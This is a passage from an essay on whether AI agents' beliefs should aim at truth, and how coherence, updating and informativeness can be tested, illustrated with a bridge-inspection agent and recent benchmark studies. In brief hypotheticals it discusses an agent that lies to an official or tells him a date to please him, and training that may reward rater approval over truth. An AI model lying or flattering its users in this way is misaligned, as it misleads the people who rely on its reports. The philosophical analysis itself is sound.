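Defenders reply that Turing offered the game as evidence of intelligence. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he said in a 1952 broadcast that he didn't want to define thinking, and the philosopher James Moor reads the game as an inductive test, in which a pass would be good evidence that the machine is intelligent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that Turing took success to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that loses because it answers too quickly or too candidly may still think. It also notes that organisers can vary the difficulty by choosing a different human player, which partly answers the complaint about partial progress. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* argues that the goal was always to produce the full range of what people can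 do, not to fool them, and that we would know a machine had reached it when we could no longer tell its performance from a person's.

This shows that Turing did not make the mistake, as Hayes and Ford partly grant, but it doesn't supply a standard for belief. A wrong sum may be evidence of a clever machine, but it is still wrong. The game is also imperfect evidence, because a vast table of stored replies could in principle pass it without anything we would call thinking or believing, though some theorists answer that such a table is impossible in the actual world. An oral examination, which Turing treats as a version of the game with one player missing, comes closer to what an engineer needs because it tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". But an engineer who examined the inspection agent this way would be judging its answers by whether they were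 true of the bridge.

The choice of aim for belief formation does not depend on whether any machine has passed the Turing test, which is disputed. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) says that leading language models now pass routinely, while the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that no reported test has kept to Turing's conditions.

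### When a false picture of the world is no defect

Language models also imitate, since pre-training adjusts them to match text rather than to fool a judge. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with no further training therefore has no beliefs.

The argument begins with the claim that each kind of state has its own standard of correctness, and that the standard for belief is truth. Whether a model's state is a belief therefore depends on what would make it defective. A machine learning model's internal states exist to help it do its job. A pre-trained language model's job is to predict the training text, so a state is correct if it improves the predictions and defective if it makes them worse. Truth is not part of that standard, so none of these states is a belief.

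Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the states represent things, and they allow that the model may contain a world model. This would be an internal picture of the world and of the people who wrote the text, and it may be the most efficient way to predict what people write. But its accuracy would then matter only as a means to prediction. Suppose the training text includes thousands of reports on the county's concrete arches, and the most efficient way to predict them is to represent every arch as dating from 1962. A few are older, but the reports rarely mention it, and the model predicts better overall by using the saved capacity elsewhere. By the standard of pre-training, nothing is wrong with this false picture, although an engineer who believed the same thing would have made an error.

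As Hofweber and colleagues say, a true picture will usually predict text better than a false one. Their point is about cases where truth and prediction conflict, because only in those cases can we tell which of the two is the standard.

The step most open to challenge is the inference from what training rewards to what a state is for. In the spirit of Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to Shanahan, one could argue that part of a language model is for representing bridges accurately, just as the heart is for pumping blood, because that is how it helps predict text. This argument has some force, but it applies only to representations that training kept because they were accurate. Training kept the picture of the arches because it was simple and close enough, so it is hard to see accuracy as its function.

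The conclusion covers pre-training alone, and Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways in which truth can become the standard.

- **Post-training.** If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. The false picture of the arches is then defective.
- **Perception.** A camera connects the model to something other than text. If the function of perception is to show how things are, states that respond to it properly can also have the job of being true.
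- **Selected text.** Developers can train a model on text that they have chosen because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true is not enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do. An archive of inspection reports that is free of errors by luck would not count, but one from which an engineer had removed every unverified date might.

Hofweber and colleagues question the first of these because raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so agreement with raters may become the model's standard. Raters who looked up our bridge would reward 1962 and mark down 1958. Cameras raise a similar doubt, because they may connect a model only to how things appear. Hofweber and colleagues leave both doubts open and note that philosophers have the same difficulty explaining how human perception connects us to the truth.

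One way to address the doubt about raters is to look at what developers do when a rater is wrong. If someone produces the signed drawings and the developers correct the reward, they are treating the raters as a fallible measure of truth. If they leave the reward alone because the raters were satisfied, approval is the standard. Teachers, too, can mark only by what they believe, but we still think pupils are meant to learn the facts, partly because a pupil who proves the teacher wrong should get the mark changed. Experiments on reward and deception address the separate question of how well this kind of training works.

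### Lying and indifference to truth

A system that doesn't aim at truth doesn't necessarily aim at falsehood. In *On Bullshit* (first published in 1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted the liar with the bullshitter. The liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it. The bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, some of which may be true, and hides that he doesn't care whether it is.

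If the agent has registered 1958 as the actual year and tells the official 1965, it is lying. If it says 1965 to please him and has registered no year as the actual one, it is indifferent to the truth. The official hears the same answer in both cases, but the agents need different repairs, because an engineer with a good enough probe might recover the correct date from the lying agent, while the indifferent agent has none to recover.

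Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to language models in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. In their view, ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing text, and it works the same way whether the text is true or false. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but think it produces hard bullshit only if it has something like intentions.

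Quattrociocchi and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how models generate text. A model draws true and false continuations from the same probability distribution, so a false statement is an expected output rather than a malfunction. They think connecting a model to documents and databases makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which users feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

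One reply is that these descriptions fit pre-training better than they fit a model whose developers have also trained it for truthfulness. Another is that the truth can still influence the distribution from which the agent draws every answer. If the agent gives "1962" a probability of 0.9 before it reads the signed drawings and 0.05 afterwards, the drawings have changed what it is likely to say, and what the drawings show depends on when the builders worked. Someone who talks purely for effect lacks this connection to the truth. The connection does not amount to a concern for truth, however, because an agent that follows whichever document it read last would follow a forgery just as readily.

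A third reply is that a system's indifference to truth doesn't by itself make its output bullshit. A tide table has no concern for truth, yet nobody calls its figures bullshit, because the people who compile it want them to be right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that ChatGPT's makers had a different purpose, which was to make it sound like a person. But then the charge depends on what a system's developers built it to do and how they check it. It may be fair for a chatbot trained only to please, but unfair for a weld-inspection agent whose developers check its answers by cutting welds open.

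### Whether belief has an aim of its own

All this assumes that truth is the standard for belief. In 1973, Bernard Williams put forward the slogan that belief aims at truth, and philosophers still dispute what it means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, some take the aim to be a purpose of the believer or a function of their cognitive system. Others take it to be a norm that makes a state a belief, much as the rules of chess make a game chess. Minimalists interpret the slogan as a less substantial claim than either of these, and some philosophers think the aim is knowledge rather than truth.

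What attracts philosophers to the slogan is how much it might explain. People can imagine whatever they like but cannot believe at will. "The weld has a crack, but I don't believe it has" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. For machines, the functional reading is the easiest to apply, because a designer can give a system the function of tracking the truth without giving it any intention to do so. (Alvin Plantinga makes a design that aims at truth a condition of warrant.)

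A truth norm also needs careful wording. "You ought to believe p if and only if p is true" would oblige the agent to believe every truth, including the number of rust flakes on the deck. It also would not forbid false beliefs, because when p is false it implies only that the agent has no duty to believe p. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, prefers Daniel Whiting's version, on which you may believe p if and only if p is true. This version forbids false beliefs without requiring the agent to believe every truth.

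Nobody can follow even that rule directly, since you would have to settle whether p is true before you could tell what the rule permits. Papineau answers that the rule can still guide us indirectly, by way of other rules we can follow, such as believing something only after considering the relevant alternatives. For the inspection agent, one such rule might be to accept a construction year only from a document that dates from the time of construction.

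Papineau thinks a truth norm makes sense but denies that belief itself gives us any reason to obey it. On his view, truth matters when we have some other reason to care about it, such as a doctor's moral duty to find out what cures a disease or a football fan's desire for the right fixture list. He sees nothing wrong with holding a false belief about the kings of ancient Assyria if the believer will never act on it or pass it on. He compares calling a belief unjustified with calling a chess move weak. Both judgments depend on a goal, so a player who has no reason to want to win has no reason to avoid weak moves.

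Papineau considers the objection that something has always gone wrong when a belief is false, and asks how much this supposed wrong matters. He imagines John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well, skips the test and believes that he is healthy. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone. If false belief were a distinct kind of wrong, it should offset some of the benefit of his peace of mind, but it is very hard to say how much.

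This is a serious challenge to the view that having beliefs obliges a machine to seek the truth, but it does much less to excuse an inspection agent from doing so. Papineau considers the argument that we should always avoid error because we constantly pass our beliefs on and can't be sure which will matter. He replies that the argument doesn't cover someone who knows that a fact will never matter, or a castaway with nobody to talk to. Neither exception applies to the inspection agent, because its job is to tell people about the bridge and it can't know which facts an engineer will need next year.

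### Aiming at success

If truth matters only for its results, a designer might aim for those results directly. Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash present an evolutionary version of this idea in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), arguing that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful behaviour over perceptions that show the world as it is. In the simulated contests they cite, creatures that perceive only how useful things are can drive accurate perceivers to extinction.

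A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a bolt is safe at tensions from 40 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, because a loose bolt slips and an overtightened one snaps. The agent can store only one of two labels for each bolt. It could label bolts "low" or "high", divided at 50, or it could label those between 40 and 60 "keep" and the rest "replace". If its only task is to list bolts for replacement, the second scheme gets every bolt right. The first scheme doesn't help, because if the tensions are evenly spread, a fifth of the bolts under each label are safe.

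But the useful labels are also true, since a bolt at 45 really is one to keep. Each scheme records one truth and leaves others out, so the case shows only that an agent with little memory should store the truths that bear on its task. Papineau would agree, since he says that beliefs about significant matters are usually worth more than beliefs about trivial ones, and that the resources needed to acquire them count too. The case does not settle the stronger claim that Hoffman, Singh and Prakash make about perception.

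Another argument for success starts from the limits of what any agent can know. The IDEAL Course's *Introduction to constructivist epistemology (theory of knowledge)* presents it as widely agreed since Kant that cognitive systems can never know the world as such. It teaches that agents should instead learn "regularities of interaction", patterns that occur consistently when they deal with their environment. Such an inspection agent might learn that gauge 7 rises when a lorry crosses, without representing the girder. The proposal limits what the agent has beliefs about, but those beliefs can still be true or false. The agent could be wrong about gauge 7, for example, if a repair crew had moved it.

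Mark Lee and Nicholas Lacey tested whether a designer's philosophy affects how an agent behaves. For *The Influence of Epistemology on the Design of Artificial Agents* (2003), they built agents whose control programs drew on two strongly contrasting philosophical positions and gave them the same tasks and goals. The agents behaved in markedly different ways, and Lee and Lacey attributed this to how each agent approached belief and knowledge. Lacey and Lee (2002) had earlier argued that basing agents on different philosophies widens the range of behaviour a system shows.

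The experiment suggests that a designer who has fixed the goals must still consider questions about belief. Two teams that agree on what the inspection agent should achieve may still build agents that behave differently. But a difference in behaviour does not by itself favour either philosophy or settle whether beliefs should aim at truth or at success.

The bridge with the brittle steel gives a better reason to prefer truth. The false belief that it dated from 1954 helped the agent choose the right tests only because the agent did not know about the steel. An agent that correctly believed the bridge dated from 1958 and contained older steel would order the same tests and could also explain them to an engineer. The false date will cause trouble elsewhere, for instance when someone uses it to look up the loads that designers allowed for at the time.

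### When the task changes

Papineau appeals to no norm in explaining why beliefs are useful. On his account, each desire has the function of producing a particular result, such as getting food. Beliefs have the function of helping whichever desires are active at the time, rather than producing a particular result of their own. They can do this only if they carry information about the environment and respond to the environment rather than to what the believer would like. He intends this as a claim about biological design, which does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do. But a designer has a practical reason to copy this arrangement if they want an agent to serve aims that nobody has chosen yet.

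The bolt example shows what the designer gains. Suppose a new standard moves the safe range from 40–60 to 50–70. An agent that stored the measured tensions can sort the bolts again without visiting the bridge. An agent that stored only "keep" and "replace" has to measure every bolt again, because "keep" covers bolts at 45, which are now unsafe, and bolts at 55, which are still safe. Or suppose the county sends a crew to adjust the unsafe bolts instead of replacing them. The crew can't work out from "replace" which way to turn the wrench, but they can from "low" and "high", labels that were no help before.

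Beliefs that a designer has adjusted to suit one decision can also mislead in the next. Suppose the bridge deck can bear 40 tonnes, and the agent's task is to recommend a limit a quarter lower, 30 tonnes. If only safe recommendations count, the agent could just as well record the deck's actual strength as 30. A route-planning program might then apply its own one-quarter margin to that figure and close the bridge to anything over 22.5 tonnes. When a 36-tonne crane has to cross to reach people trapped on the far side, the agent will report that the deck cannot hold it. An agent that believes 40 and recommends 30 can explain the margin and let the engineer decide whether to use some of it.

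Aiming at success also requires choosing whose success counts. A contractor paid by the repair, a county short of money and a driver who crosses every morning want different things from the same inspection. An agent whose beliefs serve the contractor's aims will be of little use to the driver. But all three can use a true belief about weld 14, whatever they decide to do about it.

Forming true beliefs takes time, memory and sensors, and sometimes the gain does not justify using them. A bridge alarm that sounds when the strain passes a fixed limit does not need information about the bridge's age, and its makers can judge it by whether it sounds when it should. A designer who knows every task in advance can often work in the same way. But the designer of an inspection agent that has to answer whatever an engineer asks cannot know every task in advance.

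## Testing whether beliefs are rational

Even if an agent's beliefs ought to be true, an assessor can seldom check them directly against the bridge, because nobody will cut open four hundred welds to do it. But some faults are visible without knowing the answers. If an agent's beliefs contradict one another, at least one of them is false. An agent that ignores a relevant test report is reasoning badly, even if its belief about the weld turns out to be true.

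### Beliefs held at the same time

Outright beliefs are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose the agent believes that the bridge dates from 1958, that the county built it, and that the county built no bridges before 1960. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three.

The standard for credences is the probability axioms. No credence can be below 0, and a logically certain claim must have a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. "Weld 14 has a crack" and "weld 14 has no crack" can't both be true, but one of them must be, so the credences in them must add up to 1.

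Reasonable credences can lead to inconsistent outright beliefs. Suppose that for each of 400 welds, the agent has a credence of 0.99 that it is sound, and therefore believes that it is. If the welds are independent, the agent's credence that all 400 are sound should be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.02, so it should also believe that at least one is unsound. Each of these 401 beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. The logician David Makinson described this problem in 1965, using the example of an author who stands by every statement in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Some philosophers respond that outright beliefs needn't always be consistent, while others say that outright belief takes more than a high credence. The credences are coherent, so an assessor who can measure them avoids the problem.

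### Coherence and incoherent training text

Hofweber and colleagues raise an objection to applying any of this to language models. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so their beliefs shouldn't contain any, but a language model learns from text whose authors contradict one another. If half the documents about a bridge date it to 1958 and half to 1962, a model that reproduces them well may affirm both dates, and requiring coherence would make it worse at its task.

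They accept the objection for a model that has only been pre-trained, but not for one whose later training has made truth its standard. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model that holds them must fall short of that standard.

A model trained for truthfulness still carries the effects of its pre-training, so an assessor may not be able to tell whether an inconsistency is a failure of coherence or an accurate reproduction of inconsistent sources. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling these apart by training models on artificial text whose consistency researchers control.

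An early experiment suggests that contradictory sources don't fully explain incoherent credences. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small language models on an artificial language that could only state which of two objects comes first in an order. The models' credences were incoherent although the training texts were consistent.

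One possible reason is a paradox familiar from voting. Suppose three reports rank bridges A, B and C from oldest to newest. The first gives the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each report is consistent, but a model that followed the two-to-one majority on each pair would believe that A is older than B, B is older than C, and C is older than A, which cannot all be true.

Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts that expressed their current beliefs and trained them further on those texts. This gradually made the models' credences more coherent. The texts were in a language far simpler than English. Betz and Richardson intended the result as evidence that a text predictor can become coherent, not that such models generally are.

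### A sure loss and a worse score

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that weld 14 has a crack and 0.5 that it has none. We can show what is wrong with this by treating each credence as the price the agent would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. The agent buys the bet on a crack for $0.70 and the bet on no crack for $0.50, spending $1.20. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not the weld is cracked.

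A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for whoever accepts it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite set of claims are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn this theorem into a measure of how incoherent a set of credences is. Their measure is the largest profit an opponent can guarantee by dividing a total stake of 1 among the available bets. The opponent guarantees 0.10 against our agent by selling it half of each bet. The smallest change that would restore coherence is also 0.10, since lowering each credence by that much gives 0.6 and 0.4.

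An inspection agent doesn't bet, and even if it did, it could refuse these bets. Losing money is also a practical harm, while incoherence is supposed to be a fault in the beliefs themselves. Defenders can reply that the bets only reveal the fault, because the agent values the pair at 1.20 although the pair is certain to pay exactly 1.

The accuracy argument starts from the aim of having credences close to the truth, rather than from bets. The Brier score measures their distance from the truth by adding the squared errors for the two claims.

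| Credence in crack, in no crack | Total if there is a crack | Total if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Both totals are lower for 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent can know without looking at the weld that those credences are more accurate than its own. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better however things turn out.

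Plotting the two credences on a graph shows why this happens. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible truths. Moving from (0.7, 0.5) to the nearest point on the line, (0.6, 0.4), brings the agent closer to both ends and reduces its Brier penalty by 0.02 whichever is true. No other credences are certain to score better than a coherent agent's. The Brier score is proper, so a coherent agent expects its own credences to score best, which would be impossible if others were certain to do better.

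Both arguments show that something is wrong with the pair of credences, but not which one is at fault, so neither shows that 0.6 is the right credence in a crack. If the 0.7 is based on a careful reading of the sensors and the 0.5 came from a misread question, the agent should keep 0.7 and change 0.5 to 0.3. This repair will score worse than the original pair if there turns out to be no crack, but it may still be what the evidence supports.

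### Changing credences on new evidence

Suppose one weld in a hundred of a certain type has a crack, so the agent starts with a credence of 0.01 in a crack at weld 14. This is its prior. An acoustic alarm goes off for 90% of cracked welds and 5% of sound ones, and it has just gone off at weld 14. Conditionalisation requires the agent to move to the credence it already had in a crack on the supposition that the alarm would go off:

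cr(crack | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

This new credence is the posterior. Counting welds shows why it is so low. Of 10,000 welds, 100 have cracks and 90 of those set off the alarm, but so do 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms therefore come from cracks. An agent that raises its credence to 0.9 has confused the share of cracked welds that set off the alarm with the share of alarms that come from cracked welds.

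If the alarm had stayed silent, the posterior would have been 0.001 / 0.9415, or about 0.001. Before the alarm reports anything, the agent can weight each possible posterior by how likely it is:

0.0585 × 0.1538 + 0.9415 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.01.

The result is the prior, and this is no accident. Multiplying the probability of a piece of evidence e by the credence in a hypothesis h given e yields the probability that both are true. Adding these up over every possible e gives the probability of h:

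Σ P(e) × P(h | e) = Σ P(h and e) = P(h).

An agent that conditionalises must therefore expect its posterior, on average, to equal its prior. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. The agent can still predict which way its credence will probably move. Our agent's credence has a 94% chance of falling slightly and a 6% chance of rising a lot, and only the average change has to be zero. But if the agent expects next week's scan, on average, to raise its credence in a crack, it should have raised that credence already.

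Hofweber and colleagues doubt that conditionalisation applies to present language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They also argue that when engineers change a model's beliefs by editing its weights, the model isn't responding to reasons. The first doubt has less force for an inspection agent, which receives alarm signals with known error rates. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that the requirement of coherence still applies after an edit. If engineers change the agent's date for the bridge from 1962 to 1958, it must also believe that the bridge is four years older.

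### Revising outright beliefs

The agent will hold many beliefs, such as that the deck is twelve metres wide, without a useful probability attached. The standard theory of how to revise such beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set that includes everything that follows logically from them, and sets out postulates for revising this set when the agent learns a new claim.

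Six basic postulates govern revision. The revised set of beliefs again includes all its consequences (closure) and includes the new claim (success). It includes nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs together with the new claim (inclusion). If the new claim doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them and adds the claim and what follows (vacuity). The revised set is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself (consistency), and logically equivalent claims lead to the same revision (extensionality). Two further postulates cover cases where the agent learns two things together.

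Suppose the agent believes that the bridge dates from 1962 and then finds the signed drawings, which give the date as 1958. The success postulate requires it to accept 1958, and the consistency postulate requires it to give up 1962. The postulates barely constrain its other beliefs. An agent could satisfy them and still forget everything it believed about the bridge, including the width of the deck, except the 1958 date and what follows from it. Designers who use AGM therefore also rank beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up.

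Success is also a doubtful rule for an agent that reads documents, because the agent would have to accept a false date in a forged document. Later theories allow an agent to reject new information, but the agent then needs some way to judge how reliable the source is.

Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning accounts for the reasons behind beliefs, which AGM leaves out. Suppose the alarm has led the agent to believe outright that weld 14 has a crack. An ultrasonic scan that finds sound metal is a rebutting defeater. It is a reason to believe the opposite, so the agent may conclude that there is no crack. A maintenance note that a loose bracket has been setting off the alarm is an undercutting defeater. It removes the alarm's support for a crack without suggesting that the weld is sound, so the agent should go back to what it would have thought without the alarm.

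Conditionalisation gives the same result for the note. If the loose bracket sets off the alarm 90% of the time whether or not there is a crack, the alarm is no longer evidence of a crack. The posterior probability of a crack is (0.01 × 0.90) / 0.90 = 0.01, the same as the prior.

AGM doesn't handle this case well. "The bracket is loose" doesn't contradict "weld 14 has a crack", so under the vacuity postulate the agent adds the first belief and keeps the second. It would keep reporting a crack even though the loose bracket could have set off the alarm. To avoid this, the agent needs a record that its belief in the crack depends on the alarm. The record also helps when a defeater is itself defeated. If a log shows that a crew tightened the bracket the day before the alarm, the alarm counts as evidence again.

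### How coherent current models are

Researchers usually test coherence by asking a model related questions in separate conversations. Each conversation carries nothing over from the others, so researchers can treat the answers as showing the model's credences at a single time.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) set ten consistency checks for models that forecast events. They counted a model's answers as failing a check if they were at least as incoherent as giving a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, which is now well out of date, failed the negation check 58% of the time and a version of the expected-posterior check 47% of the time.

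Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen more recent models on stock returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all fourteen events that can be built from these ranges, such as a return in either of the middle two. The opponent's guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Our agent, with its 0.7 and 0.5, is roughly midway between them at 0.10.

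Random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, at least in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time. Irrelevant remarks made its forecasts less coherent. The effect was significant when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and much larger when they said their "gut" put the probability at around 70%. Asking about all fourteen events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence. An inspection agent could likewise estimate the chances of cracks longer than five, ten and twenty millimetres in one query. That would make its report coherent, but it wouldn't show that the agent gives matching answers when two engineers ask on different days.

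The most recent results come from *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which tested seven models on the equation behind the expected-posterior check. In some items, a maintenance engineer is diagnosing a pump that has one of three faults. The model reads the inspection log and estimates the probability that the pump will fail within thirty days. In separate calls, it estimates the probability of each fault and the probability of failure given each fault. The average of these conditional failure probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the faults, should equal the first estimate.

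GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap that would be about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from consistently incoherent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers should shrink them, while Gemini's were more persistent. These comparisons rest on 83 test cases and have wide margins of error.

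In every model, answers with larger gaps were less accurate. This is partly unavoidable, because when the direct answer and the weighted sum differ widely, at least one must be far from the truth. But the weighted sum was more accurate than the direct answer in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. A large gap is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but not to replace it with the weighted sum.

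The same problem arises when researchers try to repair incoherent forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026) started with a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. For each question, they generated its opposite, a set of rival outcomes that covered every possibility, and a chain of events in which each implied the next. The forecaster answered each of these separately. Its average squared error on pairs of opposites was 0.047, slightly worse than the 0.04 of an agent with a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its opposite.

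The error was nearly five times as large on sets of three or more rival outcomes. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in people, according to *Beyond Calibration* (2026). People's estimates for a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about 1, but their estimates for three or more possibilities that cover every case add up to more than 1. An assessor should therefore ask about sets of outcomes such as a crack, a loose bolt and a faulty sensor, as well as pairs such as "crack" and "no crack".

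Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read the related forecasts and the reasoning behind each, then issue new forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, this reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Making the forecasts fully consistent by calculation alone, as we did when we changed 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, improved the score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model that reconciled the forecasts also removed every inconsistency, but its Brier score was 4% worse than the original. When the trained model couldn't see the reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on examining the reasons for the conflicting forecasts.

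### Whether models update as they should

Potash asked models what they would think if they learnt something. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how expressed beliefs actually change while a model reasons. They gave six models three kinds of question: forecasts of events, opinions from a debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. As a model reasoned step by step, a second model scored how strongly each step favoured the claim. The researchers then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change, by fitting a line:

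change in belief = slope × starting belief + constant.

If beliefs have the martingale property, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, credences of 0.3 in one claim and 0.8 in another would move 0.05 further apart in one step.

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Prompts that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. The three exceptions all came from prompts to stick to the initial view, which is odd because such prompts ought to increase entrenchment.

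A model that updates correctly can still show a positive slope. The martingale property concerns what an agent should expect given its own credences, but the fitted line depends on what actually happened. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.6 to cracks in one group of welds, where 80% have them, and 0.4 in another group, where 20% do. A perfect scan moves the average credence from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The slope is strongly positive because the agent's starting credences were too close to 0.5, even though it conditionalised correctly each time.

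The models that He and colleagues tested may have been cautious in this way at first. But in forecasting, set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which is hard to explain if the reasoning was only correcting overly cautious first estimates. Opinions have no agreed truth to check against, so caution remains a possible explanation for them.

Errors in measuring beliefs can also distort the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that run a series of experiments and warns that earlier work did not correct for such errors. If the second model happens to score a starting belief too high, the next score will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. These errors push the slope down, so they are more likely to have hidden entrenchment than produced it.

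The models that He and colleagues tested are now old, and their study looked at reasoning without new outside evidence. They describe mixed results on how models update when they do get such evidence. Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that models can update as Bayes' theorem requires after seeing many coin flips, even if they start with a biased view of the coin. Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that models did not revise their beliefs about a user's preferences as they should over several rounds of conversation. An inspection agent's work is probably closer to the second case, since much of its evidence comes in prose.

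Agents also reread their own output, which is not new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) states the martingale property for this case, which is that a model's belief should show no systematic drift when the model sees only the original question and its own earlier answers. An agent that has dated a bridge to 1962 in ten of its own notes, all based on the same plaque, should be no more confident of the date than it was after the first note.

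### How much coherence to demand

No agent can be fully coherent. If each of 400 welds may or may not have a crack, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible combinations. An agent can handle these easily if the welds are independent, but not if its beliefs link them in complicated ways. Hofweber and colleagues note that even testing a set of yes-or-no claims for consistency is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case.

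In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false, spending only as long on each as light takes to cross a proton. Checking 138 independent claims would take it roughly as long as the universe has existed. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to draw some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all.

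"Some" is vague, and lack of time shouldn't excuse every contradiction. The requirement becomes more definite once we know the agent's job. If an inspection agent reports a crack in a girder and also reports a load limit that assumes the girder is sound, it should notice the conflict, because the check is easy and a mistake could be fatal. It doesn't need to reconcile two reports from the 1970s that disagree about the paint colour.

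An assessor can't run every check, and a small fixed set is easy to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything will satisfy the checks for negation, rewording and expected evidence. It would fail a check on three mutually exclusive causes of an alarm, because its probabilities would add up to 150%. The researchers suggest drawing checks at random from a larger collection, particularly in training. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts became more consistent on those checks but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

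More coherent models are often more accurate. Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rankings for coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar also describe a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. An inspection agent could be similarly coherent and wrong if it opened the file for a neighbouring bridge. It might then believe that its bridge dates from 1971, is made of concrete and has no welds. These beliefs are consistent and agree with every page in the file, and the agent may have updated correctly on each page, but they are all false of the steel bridge it is supposed to be inspecting.

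## Testing whether beliefs say anything about the world

The agent that opened the wrong file at least had beliefs that someone could refute by visiting the bridge. A more cautious agent might report that the bridge "is performing broadly as one would expect for its age". No gauge reading contradicts this, so nobody can show it is wrong, but an engineer learns almost nothing from it.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper called a statement falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. The statement's empirical content is the class of all observations that would contradict it, and the larger this class is, the more information the statement contains about the world. Popper used falsifiability to separate empirical science from mathematics and metaphysics, but he accepted that unfalsifiable statements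 can be meaningful.

### Measuring what a belief rules out

Suppose an engineer plans to park a loaded lorry on the bridge and measure how far the deck sags. The deflection will fall into one of ten bands, each 2 mm wide, between 0 and 20 mm, and before the test all ten are equally likely. If a belief allows k of the bands, its content in bits is

content = log₂(10 / k).

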